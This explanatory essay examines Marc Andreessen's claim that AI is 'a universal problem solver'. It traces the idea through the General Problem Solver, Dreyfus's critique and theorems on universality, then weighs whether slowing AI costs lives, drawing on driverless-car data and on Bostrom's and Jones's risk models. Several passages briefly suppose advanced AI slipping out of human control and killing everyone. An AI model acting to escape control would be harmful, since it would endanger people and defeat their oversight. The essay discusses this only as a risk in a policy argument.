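# Marc Andreessen's description of AI as "a universal problem solver"

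## What the manifesto says about AI

The American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen described artificial intelligence (AI) as "a universal problem solver" in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Andreessen co-wrote Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, and co-founded the browser company Netscape. In 2009 he and Ben Horowitz started Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a firm that invests in young technology companies. The firm published the manifesto on its website on 16 October 2023. It has about 5,200 words in 15 parts, and many of its paragraphs are a single sentence. The words "We believe" appear more than a hundred times. Most of the manifesto is about subjects other than AI, including free markets, nuclear power and a future population of 50 billion. The discussion of AI is in the sixth part, "Intelligence".

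Andreessen's firm makes money when AI companies grow. It backed 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least ten more in 2023, according to TIME, citing the news site The Information. The notes to an April podcast episode, Latent Space's *Marc Andreessen introspects on The Death of the Browser, Pi + OpenClaw* (2026), describe him as fresh from raising $15 billion. This financial interest doesn't make his description of AI wrong, and his arguments deserve an answer on their merits. Andreessen (2023) applied the same standard to his opponents in *Why AI Will Save the World*, published four months before the manifesto. He wrote that anyone who draws a salary or a grant to "foster AI panic" is probably an opportunist, but that impugning motives was not enough and the arguments deserved an answer too.

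### The "Intelligence" section, line by line

Just before this section, Andreessen says endless growth depends on two resources, intelligence and energy, or "ideas, and the power to make them real". He discusses intelligence first, beginning with the human kind. He calls intelligence "the ultimate engine of progress" and says smart people and smart societies do better than others on almost any measure. He also says intelligence is in an upward spiral because markets draw in more clever people from around the world, people join with machines in larger systems such as companies and networks, and AI raises the abilities of both machines and people.

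Andreessen thinks the spiral is about to steepen into an "intelligence takeoff" that will carry human capabilities "to unimagined heights". Writers on AI risk often use "takeoff" for the point when machines rapidly surpass humans, but Andreessen means a rise in which people take part. He gives no date or measure for it, and he has since sounded more cautious about speed. a16z's summary of *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026) lists among the topics why utopians and doomers (people who expect AI to end in catastrophe) are both "too optimistic about the pace of change".

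Andreessen calls AI "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone" because "we are literally making sand think". The Philosopher's Stone was the substance with which alchemists hoped to turn cheap metal into gold. Computer chips consist largely of silicon, which manufacturers extract from sand, so in his comparison sand is the cheap material and thought is the gold. The comparison is odd for an advocate of technology, since the alchemists never found their stone, but he presumably means that AI has succeeded where they failed. He used it again in January 2026 on the Lenny's Newsletter podcast.

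The line after the alchemy is the one at issue:

> We believe Artificial Intelligence is best thought of as a universal problem solver.

Andreessen calls AI "a universal problem solver" and adds, "And we have a lot of problems to solve." He doesn't explain what he means by "universal" or "problem".

Andreessen writes that AI can save lives "if we let it", and that medicine today is "in the stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve by working on cures together. He says AI can fix scores of common causes of death, including car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," he writes, using "deceleration" to mean slowing AI's development by regulation or other means. If someone prevents an AI from existing, Andreessen calls the deaths it would have prevented "a form of murder". That charge requires some idea of how many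 people AI would save and how soon, and he provides neither.

The manifesto's section on AI ends with "Augmented Intelligence", meaning people who think better because machines help them. Andreessen says he believes in it "just as much" as in artificial intelligence, and he expects it to raise productivity, then wages, then demand, without limit. Read with these lines, his "universal problem solver" is a tool for people rather than a replacement for them.

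### From material problems to a universal solver

The idea behind the sentence appears three parts earlier, under the heading "Technology", where Andreessen writes that there is "no material problem", whether nature or technology created it, "that cannot be solved with more technology". He backs this with a list of problems that led to inventions. Starvation led to the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yield crops, fertiliser and irrigation that began in the mid-twentieth century. Pandemics led to vaccines, and darkness led to electric light. Poverty is the only problem on the list that he describes in the present tense.

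The list is good evidence that technology has made some terrible problems much smaller. It is weaker evidence that there is no problem technology cannot solve, because a list of successes leaves out the failures. The writer Alan Jacobs made the same complaint in his marginal notes on Andreessen's June essay. Even the successes are partial. For example, Andreessen wrote "we had a problem of pandemics" less than four years after COVID-19 began.

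Andreessen seems to intend the word "material" as a limit. Later in the manifesto he calls techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy", and says that abundance leaves room for religion, politics and choices about how to live. He was more explicit a few days after publication, when he and Ben Horowitz took listeners' questions on their firm's podcast, in *Why It's Time to Be A Techno-Optimist* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023). When one listener worried that people would come to depend too much on technology, Andreessen replied that expecting technology and markets to settle what life means or how to order a society puts too much of a burden on them. For that, he said, people need to look inside themselves. The firm reissued the conversation in January 2026. Judging by StationLM's transcript of that version, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben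 Horowitz* (2026), the sentence about AI as a universal problem solver never comes up, and the remark about burdens is his closest comment on it there.

Andreessen limits his premise about technology to "material" problems, but he drops that word when he applies the premise to AI and calls it "a universal problem solver." Read strictly, this description covers border disputes and unhappy marriages as well as malaria. A charitable reader will assume he still means only material problems, since he repeats that limit elsewhere.

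The description of AI also changes the manifesto's logic. The manifesto's premise is that for every material problem there is some technology that solves it, such as vaccines for one and electric light for another. Its sentence about AI claims that one technology solves all of them. This does not follow from the premise, just as a locksmith who can cut a key for any lock does not necessarily have one key that opens every lock.

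Andreessen offers a way to bridge this gap, more clearly in an interview soon after the manifesto than in the manifesto itself. In *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, James Pethokoukis asked him what the world stood to lose if governments regulated AI badly. Andreessen answered that intelligence, in people and in machines, basically means "the ability to solve problems", from small ones such as planning one's day to large ones such as producing unlimited electric power. AI is then a problem solver by definition. It also need not solve every problem directly. For example, it could help people find a drug that cures malaria.

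This is a much better argument than the bare sentence, but it assumes that people fail to solve problems mostly because they lack intelligence. Andreessen does not hold this assumption consistently. He treats energy as equally important, because ideas achieve nothing without the power to carry them out. On markets, he follows the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no central planner can run an economy because the knowledge it needs is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers. Andreessen calls the market economy "a discovery machine, a form of intelligence". The manifesto therefore already describes one powerful problem solver besides AI, and it works because nobody has all the information in one place. This view of markets is compatible with AI as a tool used by many people, each with their own local knowledge, but it is hard to reconcile with a "universal" problem solver if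 that means a single system that could work out the answers for everyone.

### A way of seeing AI, and an earlier definition

When Andreessen writes that AI is "best thought of as a universal problem solver", he is recommending one picture of AI over its rivals, not giving a definition that would distinguish AI from everything else. He identifies the rivals at the start of the manifesto as modern versions of the Prometheus myth, "Frankenstein, Oppenheimer, and Terminator". Readers can judge whether his picture draws attention to the right things, but it is hard to prove false. An AI system that fails at some task does not refute Andreessen, since he never said that any existing system could solve everything.

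Andreessen had offered a real definition of AI in June 2023, in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He described it as "the application of mathematics and software code" to teach computers to understand, synthesize and generate knowledge in roughly the way people do. He added that AI is "a computer program like any other", which takes input and produces output, and that people own and control it. This definition is specific enough to include a chatbot and exclude a pocket calculator.

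He then added two shorter descriptions, saying that AI is not killer software or robots that will "spring to life" and murder everyone, and that it could be "a way to make everything we care about better". The October description of AI as "a universal problem solver" derives from the second of these, and keeps the promise but leaves out the mathematics and code. The promise was already about as broad as it could be in June, when he expected AI to help people with everything from curing all diseases to travelling between the stars.

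In his June essay, Andreessen wrote that AI "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals", because it is not alive, and that it will no more come to life than a toaster will. He left this out of the October manifesto, but it matters a good deal for what "universal problem solver" means there. On the June essay's view, a problem solver works only on the problems people give it. Many people who fear AI would accept that a machine might one day solve almost any problem, but they doubt that such a machine would stay passive. The phrase leaves open whether the machine would have goals of its own, so a reader who has not seen the June essay could take it either way.

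### The enemies and the reading list

Near the end of the manifesto comes a part called "The Enemy". The enemies are bad ideas, Andreessen writes, and not bad people. For six decades, in his account, a "mass demoralization campaign" has worked against technology and against life under a series of respectable names. Several of these are the names under which other people discuss the dangers of AI:

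- "Existential risk" is the risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which humanity's prospects would never recover. Some researchers count AI beyond human control among its possible causes.
- "Risk management" is the everyday practice, in banks and engineering firms for instance, of working out what might go wrong, how likely it is and what to do about it.
- The "Precautionary Principle" is the rule that people should guard against serious harm before science has settled how likely the harm is. It has mild and strict versions. Andreessen attacks a strict one, which he described to Pethokoukis as the idea that no new technology should exist until someone has proved it harmless.

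Andreessen is harshest about the precautionary principle, which he calls "deeply immoral" and says would have prevented nearly all progress since the first use of fire. He also lists "deceleration" among the enemies, beside "de-growth" and "depopulation". Yet in the interview he said that all new technologies bring risks and that people should work out how to "mitigate the risks", which is a fair description of risk management. He seems to want people to build first and deal with harm as it appears, rather than hold a technology back until the harm is understood. That policy is defensible for most inventions, but it has an obvious problem with existential risks, because nobody would be left to deal with the harm.

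Instead of endnotes and citations, the manifesto has a list of 56 "Patron Saints of Techno-Optimism", whose work Andreessen tells readers to read. The list runs from Adam Smith to anonymous Twitter accounts and includes the fictional John Galt. It doesn't show which work the sentence on AI draws on, but a few of the names are plainly relevant. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the source of the "Law of Accelerating Returns", according to which technological advances feed on themselves and so speed up. In the podcast with Horowitz, Andreessen explained this with a metaphor he credits to the economist Paul Romer, in which ideas breed, so that more ideas produce more new combinations. Julian Simon, another economist, argued that people are "the ultimate resource", because more people have more ideas and therefore find more solutions. The manifesto extends this argument to thinking machines. Andreessen's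 term "Augmented Intelligence" seems to come from Doug Engelbart, a pioneer of interactive computing who spent much of his career on using computers to augment human intellect.

Andreessen takes both encouragement and caution from the physicist David Deutsch, whom he quotes near the end as saying that people have a duty to be optimistic because the future is "open, not predetermined". That is slightly at odds with a law of ever faster progress. Andreessen's answer is accelerationism, by which he means deliberately pushing technology forward so that the law comes true.

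The manifesto's list of patron saints includes Julian Simon but not Herbert Simon or Allen Newell, who with J. C. Shaw began work in 1957 on a program called the General Problem Solver.

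## The General Problem Solver and the ambition of one method for all problems

Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted the General Problem Solver (GPS) to tackle many kinds of problem with a single method. Their earlier program, the Logic Theorist, had produced its first proof in August 1956, but it was built only for logic. Laird and Rosenbloom (1992) recount in *In Pursuit of Mind* that the three did not want to keep writing a separate program for each task. They also wanted a theory of how people think, so they studied transcripts of people talking aloud as they worked on logic problems. These people tended to pick steps that brought them closer to the goal, and the three designed GPS to do the same.

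Newell (1963), in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, wrote that the program's name expressed an "aspiration that GPS should be capable of handling a wide range of tasks". The name also described how the program was built. Its core, about 4,700 words of computer memory, dealt only with abstract "objects" and "operators", where an operator is any action that turns one object into another. Everything specific to logic or to a particular puzzle sat in a separate part that Newell called a task environment. To give GPS a new kind of problem, a programmer wrote a new task environment and left the core unchanged. The 1963 version had only two complete task environments, one for logic and one for a river-crossing puzzle, so it did not yet handle the wide range of tasks Newell hoped for.

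Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, had already promised much more in a banquet speech to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, about a month after the first flowchart for GPS. The speech appeared the next year as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Simon said that the world now had machines that think, learn and create, and that in "a visible future" the range of problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied" (reprinted in Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020).

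That is about as broad as Andreessen's "universal", but Simon attached testable predictions to his claim. He said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs. The mathematician Richard Bellman objected at once. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, summarized him as calling the predictions "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist". The chess prediction came true in 1997, thirty years late.

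### How GPS crosses a river

GPS uses means-ends analysis. It finds a difference between the present situation and the goal, then chooses an action that reduces that difference. If something prevents the action, GPS treats removing the obstacle as a new, smaller problem and applies the same method to it.

In *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver*, Ernst and Newell (1967) demonstrated the method on the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross from the left bank of a river to the right in a boat that holds two people and cannot cross empty. If cannibals outnumber missionaries on either bank, the cannibals eat the missionaries.

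GPS starts with a description of the initial state, with all six people and the boat on the left bank, and a description of the goal, with everyone on the right. The program compares them and finds a difference, which is that too many people are on the left. It then looks for an operator that reduces this kind of difference. The puzzle's only operator moves the boat across with one or two people in it. A separate test rejects any crossing that gets a missionary eaten.

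Suppose GPS sends two cannibals over. Three missionaries and one cannibal remain on the left, so the difference is smaller but still there, and the same operator would reduce it further. But the boat is now on the wrong side, so GPS sets a subgoal of bringing it back. If both cannibals row it back, everyone is where they started. GPS keeps a record of the situations it has produced, so it can detect this loop and try something else, such as sending back one cannibal.

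The shortest solution takes eleven crossings. People usually get stuck at the sixth, when a missionary and a cannibal must both return to the left bank although four people have already got across. Judged by the number of people on the right bank, this is a step backwards. Means-ends analysis alone would not get GPS past this point. GPS can get past it because the loop check rules out the only other safe return trip, which would undo the previous crossing.

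### Eleven tasks

Earlier versions of GPS had solved three kinds of problem. Ernst and Newell generalised the program and gave it eleven tasks. Its performance depended heavily on whether "difference from the goal" was a useful guide.

The method worked very well on the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. GPS solved the four-disk version without a mistake. The puzzle suits the method because each subgoal is the right one if the solver always treats the largest misplaced disk as the most important difference. However, the people who prepared the task supplied that ranking of differences, which contains much of the solution.

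Water jug puzzles were harder. In one, the solver has a five-gallon jug, an eight-gallon jug and a tap, and must get exactly two gallons into the smaller jug. The solution is to fill the small jug, empty it into the large one, fill it again, and pour until the large one is full. Just before the last step, the small jug holds five gallons, which is further from two than when it was empty, so trying to shrink the difference is little help to a program.

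The General Problem Solver (GPS) could not solve the Königsberg bridge problem, which is to walk through the city crossing each of its seven bridges exactly once. Leonhard Euler proved in the eighteenth century that this is impossible. Each time walkers pass through a part of the city, they use two bridges, one to arrive and one to leave, so only the parts where the walk starts and ends can have an odd number of bridges. Königsberg had four parts with an odd number. GPS could try one route after another, but it could not show that every route must fail. Euler showed this by restating the problem in terms of odd and even numbers, which GPS could not do.

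The generalised program also failed on many logic problems that an earlier version had solved, so making it more general made it less powerful. A description of a tool as a universal problem solver should cover both how many kinds of problem it accepts and how well it solves them.

### The turn to specialised knowledge

A programmer had to formulate every problem before GPS could start. Laird and Rosenbloom count this among its main weaknesses, because much of the insight in solving a problem lies in knowing what to include. Their example is a trip from Pittsburgh to an office in California. GPS could work out that a distance of more than 2,000 miles calls for an aeroplane, and that catching one requires getting to the airport and buying a ticket. But a programmer first had to decide to include location, tickets and money and to leave out irrelevant details such as the colour of the traveller's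 coat.

The way a problem is described can also make it much easier to solve. In one puzzle that Newell and Simon studied, each letter in DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT stands for a digit. Laird and Rosenbloom point out that the puzzle becomes easier if the solver also keeps track of the carries between columns and of which letters must be odd or even. GPS had no method for discovering such improvements.

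The other trouble was that general methods were weak. Newell (1983) recalled in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* that by the mid-1960s the field had realised its main programs all used heuristic search, which means trying possible steps in an order chosen by rules of thumb. Some researchers concluded that intelligence depended less on search than on large amounts of specific knowledge. This led in the 1970s to expert systems, programs filled with specialists' knowledge of a subject such as a branch of chemistry or medicine. They handled real problems, but each only in its own field.

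Newell doubted that this was the revolution some people announced. He observed that the knowledge-rich programs kept using search, and that where they did not, the problems were very easy relative to the knowledge people had put in. By 1975 there were strong chess programs that searched a million positions per move. GPS had also influenced some of the new programs. Frustration with its rigid control structure had helped lead Newell and Simon to write knowledge as many small if-then rules, and Newell's 1967 lectures on the idea influenced the makers of DENDRAL, the first expert system. The researchers had found that general methods need a great deal of knowledge to work with, not that they were useless.

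### Alchemy as a reproach

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had attacked the whole programme early on in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), a paper published by RAND, the research institute where Newell and Shaw had worked. Dreyfus compared AI to alchemy as a warning, whereas Andreessen makes the comparison as praise. Alchemists distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt, Dreyfus wrote, and this early success kept them trying for centuries to turn lead into gold. He saw the same pattern in AI, where quick success on simple problems had convinced researchers that harder ones needed only more of the same work.

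Dreyfus thought that intelligent activities differ in kind. Computers could do well where the rules are explicit and the meaning of each item is fixed, as in simple logic. In everyday life, people first have to work out what is relevant, partly by tolerating ambiguity and noticing things at the edge of attention, and he argued that digital computers could not do this at all. He quoted Newell's admission that most of the problems in organising programs like GPS were still "unsolved to some extent". He also pointed out that adding planning to means-ends analysis presupposes an ability to tell essential steps from inessential ones, which was the ability in question.

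Seymour Papert, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replied scornfully in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He accused Dreyfus of treating difficulties that Newell and Simon had reported in particular programs as obstacles for all possible programs. Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. A program then beat Dreyfus himself, and Papert says this happened while Dreyfus's paper was in press. Papert's best point was that Dreyfus drew conclusions about every digital computer from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what a machine with a million times the capacity might do.

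Dreyfus was right that the methods of GPS would not extend smoothly to ordinary life, and right about formulation before most people in the field had faced it. But he was wrong to list translating natural language and recognising varied and distorted patterns as totally intractable for digital computers, since ordinary ones now do both. His defenders can fairly say that these computers learn from examples, whereas he mainly attacked the approach of following rules that someone wrote out. But Dreyfus had also said that this kind of work would require machines entirely different from digital computers, and it has not. His short-term advice, that people and computers should work together, each doing what they do best, has lasted better and is close to what Andreessen calls "Augmented Intelligence".

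### Three meanings of "universal"

If GPS was universal at all, it was in that it could be applied to many tasks. This is the weakest sense of the word, since a program can meet it and still be slow or clumsy, or sometimes fail.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber used the term "universal problem solver" in a mathematical sense twenty years before Andreessen. The subtitle of Schmidhuber (2003), *Gödel Machines*, includes the phrase "Self-Referential Universal Problem Solvers". A Gödel machine is a program that contains a formal description of itself, its hardware, its information about its surroundings and the goal its user has set. It searches for a proof that rewriting part of its own code would serve this goal better than leaving the code alone. It makes the change only if it finds such a proof, so it must pass up any improvement it cannot prove. Schmidhuber proves that each change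 it makes is the best available, given the machine's resources and starting assumptions.

A solver that is optimal in this sense can still be useless in practice. In *2006*, a survey of AI's history, Schmidhuber (2007) describes a search method by Marcus Hutter that works on all well-defined problems. If the fastest possible program for some class of problems needs time t, Hutter's method needs at most (1 + ε) × t + c, where ε can be as small as one likes and c is the same for every problem in the class. But c may be enormous, and the method would still count as optimal if c were a million years. The guarantee also covers only well-defined problems, so somebody must still define the problem first.

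In its strongest sense, the phrase means a machine that could solve every problem, which mathematics rules out. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a program existed, someone could build a second one that used it to predict whether the second program would stop, and then did the opposite, so the prediction would be wrong. In his reply to Dreyfus, Papert mentioned a closely related limit. No computer can have a procedure that decides every question in the predicate calculus, a standard system of logic, and he added, "Nor can humans." These results refute only the most literal reading of Andreessen's sentence, because curing malaria, for example, doesn't require solving the halting problem.

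Another theorem seems to undermine even the modest meaning. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published the "No Free Lunch" theorem for search and optimisation. It covers methods that search a finite set of candidates for the best one by testing them one at a time, without repeats. All such methods do equally well on average across every possible way of assigning scores to the candidates, so none beats picking at random.

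Suppose, for example, that there are three drugs, each of which either works or doesn't, which makes eight possible worlds. If the first drug works, four worlds remain, and the second drug works in exactly two of them. When every world counts equally, testing one drug gives no information about another, even if the two are chemically similar.

The usual reply is that real problems are not a uniform sample of all possible ones. Similar drugs often have similar effects, for example, whereas most of the worlds in Wolpert and Macready's average have no pattern at all. A method that exploits common patterns can therefore beat random guessing on a very wide range of real problems. The theorem thus allows a general problem solver, but only one whose assumptions fit the world. GPS relied on the assumption that progress means shrinking a visible difference, which fits the Tower of Hanoi much better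 than the water jug problem.

### Did Andreessen borrow the phrase?

"Universal problem solver" resembles "General Problem Solver" in both wording and ambition, but there is no good evidence that Andreessen meant it as an echo. He mentions neither GPS nor the people who made it in the manifesto, and the words are ordinary enough for him to have put them together himself.

DeepMind's early slogan is a closer precedent. Demis Hassabis co-founded the AI company in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. IBTimes UK reported its mission as to "solve intelligence and use it to solve everything else", and Fortune's wording is nearly the same. Andreessen gave Pethokoukis the same argument, that intelligence is the ability to solve problems. The slogan is a more cautious claim in one respect, because solving intelligence has to come first. In a conversation that Stanford Graduate School of Business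 (2026) published in June, Jonathan Levin asked Hassabis how the plan was going, and Hassabis answered that its broad arcs had gone "unbelievably well, perhaps".

Today's AI systems differ from GPS mainly in learning from data much of what programmers once had to write by hand. GPS needed a hand-made description of each puzzle. According to Google DeepMind, its early program DQN learned to play 49 Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. DQN's makers still had to give it the goal of maximising the score.

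## The claim that slowing AI costs lives

Andreessen's main use for the universal problem solver is saving lives, and he concludes that people who slow AI down are costing lives. He argues this in a handful of sentences and leaves several steps for the reader to supply. With those steps added, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI can solve any problem. (Stated.)
2. Common causes of death, such as car crashes and pandemics, are problems that AI can fix. (Stated.)
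3. The sooner people develop AI, the sooner it will prevent these deaths. (Unstated.)
4. AI will not kill as many people as it saves, and slowing it down would not make it much safer. (Unstated.)
5. So any deceleration of AI will cost lives. (Stated.)
6. Preventing a technology that would have saved people is morally like killing them. (Unstated.)
7. So preventing such an AI is a form of murder. (Stated.)

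The claim that "any" slowing of AI costs lives depends on the premise that AI is universal. If AI helps with some problems and not others, slowing an AI that writes advertisements would not cause any deaths. The weaker claim that delaying some AI systems costs lives needs only one good example, and fewer people oppose it. In response to the manifesto, Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for a deceleration of AI in science and medicine. A person can want to hold back the most powerful general systems while speeding up medical ones. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has proposed a similar approach to technology in general.

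"Cost lives" is also ambiguous. It could mean that some people would die who would otherwise have lived, or that more people would die overall. Closing a bridge for repairs may delay an ambulance and lead to a patient's death, but it may save many more people by preventing a collapse. Andreessen is almost certainly right in the first sense, but so is anyone who says the same of most safety measures. His claim counts against slowing AI only in the second sense, and whether it is true in that sense depends on how dangerous AI is, which he does not discuss in the manifesto.

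### Cars, medicine, pandemics and friendly fire

Driverless cars are the best evidence for the weaker claim. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, compared Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers. The taxis covered about 50 million miles without a driver in four cities from 2021 to 2024. Per mile, they had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same places, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police.

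Driverless car companies had to report even minor scrapes, which ordinary drivers rarely mention, so the IIHS researchers kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. That left 64 crashes involving Waymo's cars in driverless operation, so the results for single cities are uncertain. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven little. Other companies did not publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

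Waymo's own researchers reached similar results in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo, the study found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. Waymo's safety data now cover 271.3 million miles through June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% less frequent.

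Even this distance is too short to test separately whether the cars cause fewer deaths. Americans suffer a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so average human driving over the same distance would cause only about three deaths. Still, cars that so rarely injure people seriously probably also kill fewer of them. Waymo also cites a RAND model in which releasing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much better ones.

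So delaying cars like these probably leads to more deaths. But Waymo's system is specialised for driving, and the case for it doesn't depend on AI being a universal problem solver. Waymo also slows its own releases slightly by testing each new version first.

The evidence from medicine is impressive but less direct. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) describes Microsoft's test of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, on case records that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes each week. The system made the right diagnosis in up to 85% of the cases, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians, and was more cost-effective.

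Microsoft tested diagnosis on published case records and did not measure lives saved. A correct diagnosis saves a life only if the patient's doctor would have missed it and the patient can get treatment in time. A hospital trial that counted deaths would be much better evidence for Andreessen.

AI has helped to find at least one treatment for a pandemic disease that later proved effective in a trial. Early in 2020, researchers at the British company BenevolentAI used AI to search for existing medicines that might treat COVID-19, and picked out the arthritis drug baricitinib. In the RECOVERY trial, which had about 8,000 hospital patients, it reduced deaths by 13%. This fits the manifesto's picture of people and machines working on cures together. It also shows that the speed of AI is not all that matters, because doctors could not know that the drug worked until the trial was over.

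AI could also help someone start a pandemic. Hong and colleagues tested part of this worry in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This is reassuring about beginners using the models of mid-2025, but it is much weaker evidence about trained biologists or the considerably stronger models of late 2026.

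Friendly fire kills far fewer people than pandemics, so it is a strange example to list beside them. AI might well help soldiers recognise their own side, but an army that aims better may also kill more of its enemies, so total deaths in war might not fall. Andreessen argued in his June essay that AI would reduce wartime deaths in general by helping commanders and politicians make better decisions. That would matter more than reducing friendly fire, but it is a prediction about how leaders would use the technology.

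### The people who die waiting

Andreessen is right that delay has victims and that they are easy to overlook. Economists and doctors have argued about this for decades over new drugs. When a regulator approves a dangerous drug, the people it harms can be identified and their families can go to the newspapers, but people who die while the regulator takes two extra years over a good drug usually never learn that it would have saved them. Even an honest official therefore has a reason to be too cautious. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that stricter American drug rules had done patients more harm than good, mainly because fewer new drugs reached the market.

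Congress had passed those rules in 1962 after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States. Frances Kelsey, an official at the US drug regulator, had refused to approve the drug without better evidence of its safety. Many American children were born healthy because of her delay. Whether a delay does good or harm depends on the drug, and the regulator has to decide before anyone knows for certain which it will do.

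The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes the case against delay on a much larger scale in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Superintelligence here means, roughly, AI far more capable than people. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, so a world without such AI is not safe. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who will die without surgery but may also die during it.

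### How much safety a year has to buy

Surgery can kill the patient, and Andreessen leaves out the comparable risk from AI. Advanced AI might cause enormous numbers of deaths through misuse, or because people lose control of it, and a delay might give researchers time to make that less likely.

Suppose that a one-year delay means 6 million people die whom AI would have saved. That is about a tenth of everyone who dies in a year. The world has about 8.2 billion people. The delay breaks even if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by an amount p, such that

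p × 8.2 billion = 6 million.

This gives a p of about 0.0007, or 0.07 percentage points. The calculation assumes that only people now alive count, that a death is equally bad at any age, and that the delay reduces the risk.

The last assumption is the easiest to doubt. If there is only a one-in-three chance that the extra year helps at all, it has to lower the risk by 0.22 points when it does. If the delay gives the lead to a less careful developer, it may raise the risk, adding to the deaths caused by the delay itself. The result also depends on the figure of 6 million. If AI could have prevented every death that year, about 62 million, the delay would have to lower the risk by 0.76 points. That number of preventable deaths is probably far too high for the near future. Bostrom himself doubts that systems just short of human-level AI would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments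 have to go through trials and then reach patients around the world.

A reduction of 0.07 percentage points is only about a seventieth of the risk for someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone. If the whole risk is 0.01%, no delay can reduce it by that much. Andreessen seems to think the risk is about that low, since he compared the chance of AI coming to life with that of a toaster doing so. His claim that any deceleration costs lives therefore depends heavily on his view that the risk is tiny.

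### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did a great deal to spread the worry that AI could destroy humanity, so the conclusions of his 2026 paper may come as a surprise. Like the calculation above, the paper counts only people who already exist. They have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everybody at once, launching beats never launching when

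(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%.

This result depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%, according to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The calculation also compares building superintelligence with never building it, an extreme alternative that few advocates of a delay propose.

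Bostrom therefore also asks how long to wait if safety research lowers the risk over time. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best choice in his model is to launch immediately when the risk starts at 5%, wait about eight months when it starts at 20%, and wait more than nine years when it starts at 50%. In the 20% case, waiting a year lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and because they would have had an 80% chance of surviving an immediate launch, their deaths lower the average chance of survival by about 2 points. The best wait is short because the gain and the loss nearly balance.

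However, the 2.5% annual death rate is much too high for the next few years. It comes from spreading deaths evenly so that people have 40 years left on average, but deaths are concentrated in old age. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is under 0.8% of the population a year. With a death rate close to that, his formula would give a wait of several years in the 20% case instead of eight months.

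In a later version of the model, researchers learn fastest once they have the finished system to test. The best course is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for months or a few years before full release, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". That is hard to reconcile with the view that any deceleration costs lives. Bostrom shares some of Andreessen's suspicion of pauses in practice. He warns that a pause might come too early, drive the work into secret military projects or quietly become permanent, and he says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström still read the paper as an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

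The answer changes if future people count. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) argues that even very long delays can be worth it if they lower existential risk. If humanity could last another billion years, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point adds 10 million years of expected future, far more than a ten-year delay takes away. The two papers do not contradict each other, because they differ about whose lives to include. The earlier one should be awkward for Andreessen, since he wants a future population of 50 billion, most of whom have not been born.

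### Jones on wealth and longer lives

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how large a one-off risk of killing everyone would be worth taking for an AI that raised economic growth from 2% to 10% a year.

How much risk from AI is acceptable depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. On one common assumption, an average American's wellbeing today scores 6 on a scale where infinite wealth would score only 7. Ordinary growth would bring people closer to 7 anyway, so AI mostly gets them there sooner. Jones finds that the largest acceptable risk is then 4.9%, or 7.1% if AI made everyone infinitely rich at once. If extra money loses its value more slowly, the acceptable risk can be much higher, about 35% in one of his examples.

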